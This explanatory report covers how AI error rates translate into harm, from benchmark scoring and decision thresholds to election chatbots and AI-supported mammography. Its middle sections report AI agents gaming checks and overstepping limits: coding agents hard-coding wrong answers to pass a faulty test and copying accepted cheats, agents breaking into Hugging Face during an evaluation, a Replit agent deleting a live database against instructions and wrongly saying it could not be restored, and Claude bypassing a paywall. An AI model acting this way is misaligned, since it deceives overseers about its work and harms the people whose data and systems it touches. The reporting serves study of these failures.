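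### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this helps explain why hallucinations persist after post-training.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 but gives 36 false answers. A developer who wants the highest score will prefer the version that guesses.

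Kalai and colleagues propose taking off marks for wrong answers. Someone first chooses a confidence level, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and the *pt* terms cancel to leave *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*.

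A wrong answer loses 1 point when *t* is 50 per cent, 3 points when *t* is 75 per cent (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points when *t* is 90 per cent. With a 3-point penalty, the model that guesses in the example above has an expected score of −44, while the model that abstains still scores 60.

The right value of *t* depends on the setting. In a pub quiz, a wrong guess scores the same as a blank, so *t* can be zero. A lawyer who wants a precedent to cite in court is harmed far more by an invented case than by the answer "I don't know", so *t* should be high. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm varies with the application and its users. They suggest stating *t* in each question's instructions, so that a single model can learn to adjust how readily it answers.

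Their case is theoretical, since they did not train models under the new marking scheme to see whether hallucinations fell. The scheme also relies on the model having a good estimate of its chance of being right. A model that is 95 per cent confident in answers that are right only half the time will keep answering and losing points, even when *t* is 90 per cent.

### Chatbots and the 2026 US midterm elections

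Questions about how to vote are hard for chatbots to answer correctly. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies online disinformation, points out that the rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An answer that was right two years ago may now lead someone to show up to vote on the wrong day.

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, and described it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The researchers took questions from Google's most common search suggestions and collected about 152,000 answers covering 63 close races. In a sample from October 2026, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact.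 The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across all the questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of these errors, and the nonprofit concluded that accuracy depended more on the product than on the question.

Looking up current information should help with rules that change, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. Before the October test, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had reported that two of its models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, searched the web for 92 and 95 per cent of its test questions about the midterms. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. The newspaper analysed more than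 3,000 guides and found frequent mistakes. ChatGPT, for example, listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The chatbots often cited websites containing false information, and some of those websites also seemed to be AI-generated.

Other tests give different figures because they measure different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An answer can be incomplete without containing a false statement, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 13.9 per cent. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voting questions, although AI products were becoming more accurate.

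An error rate also does not show how many people would lose a vote. Innovating for the Public Good judged that 5.9 per cent of the voting answers could mislead someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. More than half of the wrong or outdated answers therefore contained mistakes that it did not expect to mislead anyone in these ways. A missing answer can do harm too. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32 per cent of the replies were refusals, error messages or blanks, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker who gets no answer must look elsewhere, and may not find the information in time.

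### Objectives that stand in for what people want

A goal-seeking system needs an objective that a computer can measure. That objective is often only a stand-in for what the system's owner wants, just as arrests are a stand-in for crimes. A delivery firm that wants satisfied customers might tell a software agent to reduce the number of open complaints. The agent could do so by closing complaints without resolving them.

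A measure that poorly reflects the intended goal can cause more trouble for an agent than for a predictor, because the agent tries out actions and may find one that improves the measure while making the real situation worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In programming, for example, developers often judge code by whether it passes automated tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could follow the rules by submitting a correct program that failed that one test, or by stopping and reporting the problem. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the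 rules to pass, such as by writing a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

In Vaid's first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In a later experiment, Vaid added a sentence telling the agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 out of 68 cheated. Among 68 agents in teams that saw neither this sentence nor any earlier work, 4 cheated. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, but the added sentence drew attention to the visible tests.

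An agent may also try to find out how people will score it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### Behaviour learned in a different environment

Even with a good objective, an agent can learn the wrong habit. Suppose developers train an office assistant on practice computers where every folder named "old" contains rubbish, so deleting these folders always earns a good score. On a real computer, a folder named "old" might hold the only copy of last year's accounts. Deleting rubbish and deleting folders named "old" earned the same score in practice, so the developers could not tell from a perfect score which of the two the agent had learned.

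An agent can also behave differently when other agents are present. Developers often test agents one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in teams that read and build on each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models to see whether cheating would spread in such teams. Vaid fixed the plan for each experiment in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

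In most of the team experiments, each agent could open a shared file of code its teammates had submitted. A label usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission. Vaid varied the file's contents. The following results are all for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but come from several experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
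|---|---:|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat, accepted, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat, accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat with no label, and a teammate's warning | 20% |

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take acceptance as a sign of permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. The file also gives agents a working way to pass a test that every honest program fails, which would help explain why many copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

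An honest teammate could send a chat message pointing out that the test was faulty and repeating the rule. Where the cheat had no label, one such message cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. But once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has also passed hidden tests, which agents cannot write code to match.

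Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours but no labels. Vaid programmed one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent cheated instead of 30. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

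The rate of cheating also depends on the model. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised it from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may not hold in other settings.

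Some of the effect carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty file, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty file. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The results therefore do not measure how often cheating begins in ordinary use, but they show that testing an agent alone can poorly predict how it will behave in a team.

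### Errors over many steps

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take dozens of steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

chance that all *n* steps succeed = *r*ⁿ

At 99 per cent reliability per step, the chance of getting through 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

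| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Small improvements in the reliability of each step therefore matter greatly in long tasks. An agent must be about 99.8 per cent reliable at each step to complete 50 steps without an error nine times out of ten.

Errors at different steps of a task are often not independent, because one cause can produce many of them. Suppose an agent misunderstands 1 in 100 of its 50-step tasks and gets every step of that task wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other 99. It gets 99 per cent of steps right and completes 99 per cent of its tasks. If its errors were independent, the same reliability per step would let it complete only about 61 per cent. But when it fails, it gets all 50 steps wrong, which could do much more damage than a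 single error.

Reliability can also fall during a task. An agent may handle the first few steps well and then lose track of an instruction it received at the start. An average from short tests will then make long tasks look safer than they are. The chance of a flawless run is the product of the reliability at each step, given that all earlier steps went well, so testers need to measure reliability late in a task as well as at the beginning.

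The formula also treats every error as final, but agents can often correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of its steps right and corrects four out of five of its errors before they matter. Only 0.2 per cent of its steps then leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 50 steps successfully rises from 61 to about 90 per cent.

To recover from an error, an agent needs a reliable sign that it occurred. A crash is an obvious sign, but a program that passes a faulty test gives a false sign of success, as in Vaid's experiments. The agent must also still be able to undo the action. It can correct a draft email, for example, but cannot take back a confidential email that the recipient has already read.

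### The same mistake on live data and on a copy

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, said on social media that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent then reported that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's restore function and it worked.

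An instruction not to change anything gave Lemkin little protection, because the agent was still able to delete the records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. If an equally unreliable agent had run the same command on a test copy, Lemkin would have had to make a new copy, but no real records would have been lost.

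An operator can prevent an agent from mistakenly deleting live records by allowing it to read them but not delete them. If the agent needs to make changes, the operator can require a person to approve any deletion. If records are still deleted, a backup can make the loss temporary. It protects only the data it contains, so a nightly backup may still leave a business without a day's orders. A backup is also of little use if the agent has permission to delete it.

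A backup cannot undo a disclosure. Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, reported a case in which the problem was that Claude had obtained the data, so nothing needed restoring. The owner of such data has to rely on controls that stop an agent from reaching it.

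## How does the setting turn an error rate into an amount of harm?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can quantify the difference in harm between deleting a test database and deleting a live one. The harm from each kind of mistake determines a threshold for the probability that an output is right. Above that threshold, acting does less harm on average than not acting.

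### The action threshold

Suppose a bank's system estimates the probability, *p*, that a payment is fraudulent. Let *a* be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and *m* the cost of a miss (a false negative), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank blocks the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so blocking costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average. Letting the payment through costs *pm* on average. Blocking is cheaper when

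(1 − *p*)*a* < *pm*

Adding *pa* to both sides gives *a* < *p*(*a* + *m*), so the bank should block the payment when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Kalai and colleagues proposed a marking scheme for language models that uses the same formula in reverse, calculating the penalty for a wrong answer from a threshold.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the threshold for classifiers in general, although doctors had used similar reasoning for decades. The harm from each type of error can be measured in money, wasted time or severity of illness. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, because doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. A hospital therefore has to decide how many unnecessary tests it would accept to avoid missing one cancer, but it does not have to value a missed cancer in pounds.

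The threshold can vary from case to case within one organisation. In an example of Elkan's, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because this annoys the customer. If it approves a payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2 per cent of the amount if it is honest. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40 per cent, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability is above 4 per cent, even though many such payments are probably honest.

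### One output in three settings

Suppose three calibrated systems each assign a probability of 0.7, one to an email being spam, one to a patient having cancer, and one to a suspect having committed a crime. The harm values below are illustrative, and their units differ from row to row.

| Action | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Action threshold | Average cost of acting | Average cost of not acting |
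|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hide the email | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Recall the patient for a further test | 1 | 50 | about 0.02 | 0.3 | 35 |
| Jail the suspect | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 29.7 | 0.7 |

The email program should leave the message in the inbox, because the user can delete spam in a second but may never find a hidden job offer. The hospital should recall the patient, and the court should not jail the suspect.

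All three systems have the same error rate. If each organisation acted on 100 such cases, about 30 of its actions would be mistakes. Depending on the organisation, the result would be hidden messages, unnecessary tests or innocent people in jail.

### When the stated probability is wrong

The threshold works as intended only if the probabilities are calibrated. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that hold under perfect calibration for anyone who acts on a system's probabilities, however much they lose from each kind of error. Their average loss will be what they expected, and no other way of turning the same probabilities into actions would make that loss lower.

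Real systems are never perfectly calibrated, but the damage depends on the setting. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a formula for it. If the miscalibration changes the decision, then

extra cost per case = (*a* + *m*) × the gap between the true frequency and the threshold

A wrong probability adds no harm if it does not change the decision. Suppose all three systems in the table give a probability of 95 per cent when the true frequency is 70 per cent. The email program now hides messages that it should have left alone, which adds harm of 10 × 0.2, or 2 per message. The hospital would have recalled the patient anyway, and 95 per cent is still too low for the court, so the error adds no harm in either case.

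Recalibrating the system removes this kind of loss, but it corrects only averages. Half of the people with a score of 70 per cent may have a true probability of 45 per cent and the other half 95 per cent. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the organisation would act on all of them, although it should act only on the second half. It needs a better model or more information to tell the two halves apart.

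*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more cautious rule for people who know that calibration is imperfect. The decision-maker considers every pattern of true probabilities consistent with the calibration the developer can guarantee, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. With no guarantee, the decision-maker ignores the forecast and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which for the court in the table means releasing every suspect. With full calibration, the cautious rule is the same as the ordinary one. In tests on two datasets, it did better than the ordinary rule when the data changed and only slightly worse when they did not.

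### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Sometimes people can gather more information before deciding whether to act. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test first, or treat at once. It derives two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, order the test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

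*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule for software that can defer a case to a person. Suppose that the reviewer is always right and that each review carries a loss of *r*. An automatic "no" has an expected loss of *pm*, which is less than *r* when *p* is below *r*/*m*. An automatic "yes" has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*a*, which is less than *r* when *p* is above 1 − *r*/*a*. Between these two thresholds, review has the lowest expected loss.

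In their heart disease example, the penalty is 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss. The lower threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, and the upper one is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The software therefore clears patients below 0.05, diagnoses those at 0.8 or above, and sends everyone else to a doctor. For a patient with a 0.7 probability of disease, the average penalty would be 14 for an automatic "no" and 1.5 for an automatic "yes", so a review, at 1, is the best choice.

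If a review cost 4 or more, it would never be worthwhile, and the rule would go back to a single threshold of 5/25, or 0.2, where an automatic "yes" and an automatic "no" both cost 4.

Cui and colleagues simulated this arrangement with the records of 918 patients, keeping the penalty for a review at 1. When the penalty for a false alarm was 4, the software sent between 28 and 43 per cent of patients to a doctor, depending on the model and the penalty for a miss. When the false-alarm penalty was 12, it sent between 60 and 71 per cent.

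Deferral also makes high-confidence mistakes more dangerous than low-confidence ones. Cui and colleagues compare two classifiers that each classify three out of four patients correctly. Both misclassify the same healthy patient, but one gives that patient a 0.7 probability of disease and the other gives 0.8. Under the heart disease rule, a doctor would see the patient in the first case, but the software would make a false diagnosis in the second. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice this difference.

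### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction is another way to choose which cases to defer, and it does not require calibrated probabilities. A conformal predictor gives a set of labels instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the true label.

To build a prediction set with a 90 per cent guarantee, a developer might set aside 99 cases with known labels. The developer scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the true label. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new case, the set includes every label for which 1 minus the system's probability is no higher than the cut-off.

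Suppose the system gives a new case a 0.7 probability of "yes" and 0.3 of "no", so the scores are 0.3 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no". With a cut-off of 0.4, the set contains only "yes", and the software can act. With a cut-off of 0.75, the set contains both labels, and with a cut-off of 0.2, it is empty, so in either case the software passes the decision to a person.

The guarantee holds if new cases come from the same source as those set aside, but it applies only to the average over all cases. If 1.7 per cent of trucks have a failing part, a predictor can meet a 90 per cent target by including the right label for 92 per cent of the sound trucks and none of the failing ones.

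In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) ran 3,150 tests on 15 datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and hospital readmissions. The ordinary method met its target of including the right label in 90 per cent of its prediction sets overall, but the average for rare cases was only 30.5 per cent. For failures in truck air-pressure systems, the figure with one kind of model was 0.8 per cent.

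The remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each class, using only set-aside cases of that class. This raised the average for rare cases by 61.7 percentage points, to 92.2 per cent. But it also raised the share of all cases without a single clear answer from 12.5 to 38.3 per cent, so people would have to review about three times as many. The separate cut-offs are also unreliable when there are few examples of the rare class, and Singh and colleagues recommend other methods when there are fewer than 50.

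To judge whether the extra reviews are worth paying for, Singh and colleagues calculate a break-even cost of review:

break-even cost = (average cost of errors without review − average cost of errors with review) / share of cases reviewed

Suppose errors cost a bank an average of 34 pence per payment without review, and 14 pence when employees review 40 per cent of payments. Review then prevents 20 pence of losses per payment, so the bank breaks even if each review costs 20/0.4, or 50 pence.

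In the tests, where a false alarm cost 1, the break-even cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. The higher figure overstates what a review is worth, because flagging a doubtful case without any review costs at most 1. A break-even cost above 1 mainly reflects how poorly the single threshold that Singh and colleagues used for comparison worked with those models' probabilities.

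Reviewers also have limited time. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and 383 need review, a team that can handle 300 a day falls further behind. The organisation must then hire more people, accept delays or settle for a weaker guarantee.

### Stating uncertainty as a cost

A doctor who sees a probability of 30 per cent on a screen still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, tried converting such probabilities into expected costs, using the example of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke and that wearable devices can detect.

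In this model, a false alarm costs $690, which covers a confirmatory test and a doctor's appointment. The cost of a miss is the price of treating a stroke, $44,929, multiplied by the yearly chance of having one. For someone with a 30 per cent probability of atrial fibrillation, following up costs $483 on average (70 per cent of $690). The cost of doing nothing depends on the person's risk of stroke.

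| Yearly risk of stroke after a miss | Cost of a miss | Action threshold | Average cost of doing nothing at 30% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | $1,123 | 0.381 | $337 |
| 3.7% | $1,662 | 0.293 | $499 |
| 5.5% | $2,471 | 0.218 | $741 |

The same 30 per cent output therefore justifies a follow-up for people in the second and third rows but not the first.

Bench then tested whether expected costs help in choosing which predictions to discard. Discarding those with the highest expected cost, instead of those with the lowest confidence, reduced average costs by 3.5 per cent at the lowest stroke risk and 13.2 per cent at the highest. When random noise was added to the sensor data, discarding by expected cost raised average costs by 0.5 per cent at the lowest risk and reduced them by 12.9 per cent at the highest. Some of the difference came from the methods' different action thresholds.

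Bench calls this a toy model. It treats each missed reading as a missed diagnosis, although a wearable device takes many readings, and it assumes that discarding a reading costs nothing. The study also did not test whether doctors make better decisions when they see costs.

### Whose costs count

Bench warns that a cost shown without its assumptions can look more objective than it is. The model's $44,929 covers treatment but not the harm a stroke does to the patient's life. If the patient would value avoiding that harm at another $500,000, the threshold in the first row falls from 38 to about 5 per cent.

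In the German loan data that Elkan discusses, a bank earns 1 from a loan that the customer repays and loses 5 from one that the customer does not. On these figures, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above one in six. Elkan notes that refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The effect on applicants differs. If someone who would have repaid loses 4 by being refused, perhaps because they cannot open a business, the full cost of a wrong refusal is 5, including the 1 the bank would have earned, and the threshold rises to one in two.

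The formula works with either set of losses, so it doesn't determine whose losses to count. A bank that sets its own threshold has little reason to include the applicant's losses unless a law makes it compensate people for wrong refusals.

### Decision curves

People who disagree about costs may still agree on which system to use. Decision curve analysis, a method that medical researchers introduced in 2006, compares systems over a range of thresholds. For each threshold, *t*, it calculates

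net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

where *n* is the number of people. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative that the threshold implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more, but not if it were lower. He considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each false positive cancels a quarter of a true positive.

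Suppose 100 of 1,000 men have cancer. Test A finds 95 of them but also flags 400 healthy men, while test B finds 70 and flags 90 healthy men. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men.

| Policy | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biopsy everyone | 52.6 | −125 |
| Use test A | 73.9 | −5 |
| Use test B | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 |

Test A is best for men with thresholds between about 1 and 7.5 per cent, and test B for those between about 7.5 and 44 per cent. If one doctor prefers a threshold of 10 per cent and another prefers 30 per cent, both can choose test B without agreeing on a threshold.

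Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest treating the threshold as a preference and recommending a model if its benefit is highest across the range of preferences that people might reasonably hold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent for software that reads breast cell samples. At 5 per cent, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30 per cent it counts about 2.3 times as much.

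A decision curve is less helpful when the best policy changes within the range of thresholds being considered, as it does here at 7.5 per cent. Patients can often choose their own threshold, but a judge in a criminal court must apply a single one, even when the suspect and the public want very different thresholds.

### Losses that nobody can price or undo

Anyone who acts on uncertain outputs already weighs one harm against another, as the man who would accept a biopsy at 20 per cent does, even though many people would refuse to put a value on a death or a year in jail. Stating the ratio between the harms openly at least lets others dispute it.

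However, the ratio implied by someone's behaviour may be wrong. A court that jailed suspects whenever the probability of guilt exceeded 60 per cent would be treating a wrongful jailing as only one and a half times as bad as a wrongful release. Most people would take this as a reason to change the court's practice, not as evidence about how bad wrongful jailing is.

Irreversible losses raise a different problem because the simple formula compares acting now with never acting, and leaves out waiting. Suppose a tumour has a 70 per cent chance of being malignant, an unnecessary operation does 10 units of harm and an untreated cancer does 20. The threshold for operating is a one-in-three chance of malignancy, so the formula favours surgery. But if the surgeon can wait a week for a conclusive test, and the delay does 1 unit of harm, waiting is better, since operating at once does 3 units of unnecessary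 harm on average. Adding the option to wait is enough to handle many irreversible decisions, provided the decision-maker can learn something useful in time.

Averages can also hide the risk of a disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives has the same expected number of deaths as the certain loss of one life. Cui and colleagues similarly criticise average error for giving no extra weight to rare but catastrophic failures. An organisation can count very large losses more heavily, or set a limit on the probability of the worst outcome before it compares averages. Someone has to choose the weight or the limit, and there may be little data on events that have never happened.

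### Rights

Giving more weight to false positives cannot fully represent a right. The probability threshold for acting is *a*/(*a* + *m*), where *a* is the harm from a false positive and *m* is the harm from a miss. However large *a* is, this threshold stays below 1 as long as a miss does some harm, so a high enough probability always justifies acting.

Suppose 1,000 people watched a football match and 995 climbed the fence without paying, but nobody knows which. Each spectator is 99.5 per cent likely to be guilty. A court that minimised expected harm, with a threshold of 99 per cent for punishment, would punish all 1,000, including the five who paid. Legal philosophers have long debated such cases, and a common view is that the figure describes the crowd and not any particular spectator, and that each person has a right to be judged on evidence about what he or she did.

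Supporters of the expected-cost approach can treat rights as limits on the available actions. The court first rules out punishment without individual evidence, then compares the expected costs of the remaining options, such as checking ticket records or dropping the case. A probability alone could then justify investigating someone but never punishing them.

Such limits will also let some guilty people go free. No one can have an absolute right never to be punished by mistake, because every court sometimes convicts the innocent, and only abolishing punishment would prevent that. A right to a fair procedure, including a chance to see and answer the evidence, is more workable.

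### One model, many decisions

Expected harm is calculated by adding up the harm from separate decisions, but the harm to a person can depend on how the mistakes combine. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's screening program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. The programs make 1,000 wrong rejections in total.

If the ten programs make their errors independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a given applicant is one in ten billion, and only about two applicants in 1,000 receive five or more wrong rejections. If all ten employers use the same program and it gives an applicant the same result every time, 100 people receive ten wrong rejections each and the other 900 receive none. The error rate and the number of errors are the same, but in the second case 100 people cannot get a job with any of the ten employers.

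One rejection may take up only an afternoon of an applicant's time, but ten may end their career. An accurate calculation of harm would therefore assess everything that happens to an applicant together, rather than each rejection separately. No employer can do this alone because employers don't see each other's decisions, but the program's supplier or a regulator might be able to.

One advantage of sharing a model is that once someone finds the fault, the supplier can correct it for all ten employers at once, whereas separate programs may each need their own investigation. But when every employer rejects the same people, each is less likely to hire one of them, see that person do well and discover the mistake.

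### Decisions that change the data

An organisation usually uses past cases to estimate probabilities and harms, but its own decisions affect which cases it sees next. Closer policing, for example, produces more of the arrests that some risk scores rely on. A lender, by contrast, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Suppose the German bank's model gives seasonal workers a 25 per cent risk of default when the true figure is 10 per cent. The bank refuses them all, because it lends only when the risk is below one in six. Next year's data contain no loans to seasonal workers, so the model repeats its error, and the bank's records show no sign of a mistake.

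The bank could test its model by lending to 100 of these workers chosen at random. By the model's estimate, the bank would lose 50 (75 loans earning 1 each, minus 25 losing 5 each). In fact, it would gain about 40 and discover that it had been turning away good customers. The bank would reject the test if it considered only the expected profit from this year's loans, but might run it if it also considered later years.

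Experiments of this kind are harder to justify when a wrong decision could kill someone. A hospital's decisions can also distort its data. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients with a high predicted risk, and few of them fall ill because the care works. A new model trained on these records may rate similar patients as low-risk, and the hospital may then stop giving them the care that kept the earlier patients well. To avoid this, the hospital needs to record who received the care and estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate requires comparable patients who did not receive the care, and there are fewer of them when the hospital treats more of its high-risk patients.

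## What has happened when clinicians and patients acted on outputs?

Medical researchers can sometimes measure whether a system helps patients by randomly choosing which patients or clinicians get it. One such trial, in Swedish breast screening, had good results. The evidence is weaker for a widely used hospital alert and for chatbots that advise patients, whose users have less time or knowledge to catch mistakes.

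### Breast screening in Sweden

Lund University explains that in traditional screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The Swedish trial used software to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

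*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with ordinary double reading among about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one or the other. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
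| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from earlier results of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. In those results, the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

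The difference in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but the 12 per cent difference in interval cancers was not. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. That upper figure is within the limit of 20 per cent more that Gommers and colleagues had set in advance, so the trial met its main goal. It showed that reading with AI is unlikely to be much worse than double reading, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

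Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Radiologists might have found some of them then, at a later stage. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next round of screening could provide better evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women if the software helped them find cancers early.

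### Why mistakes in screening do limited harm

Most women whom radiologists recall after a mammogram do not have cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an analysis of the trial's first 80,033 participants. Radiologists recalled 2.2 per cent of the women in the AI group and found cancer in 0.61 per cent of the whole group. About 28 per cent of the recalled women in that group had cancer, compared with about 26 per cent in the other group.

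Before any surgery, a recalled woman has more scans and, if they look suspicious, a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for testing. These tests prevent most false alarms from leading to cancer treatment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that a false alarm can still cause anxiety and an unnecessary procedure.

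A radiologist also reads the images that the software scores low, so no one is cleared on the score alone. When researchers ran the trial's version of the software on past mammograms, it gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. A clinic that sent women with lower scores home without a radiologist's reading would have missed about one in eight of these cancers, so the same error rate would do much more harm there than in Sweden.

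If the software and the radiologist both miss a breast cancer, there is usually another chance to find it. Sweden invites most eligible women back for screening after 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. This helps if the cancer grows slowly, but a fast-growing one may be much harder to treat by then.

### The Epic sepsis alert

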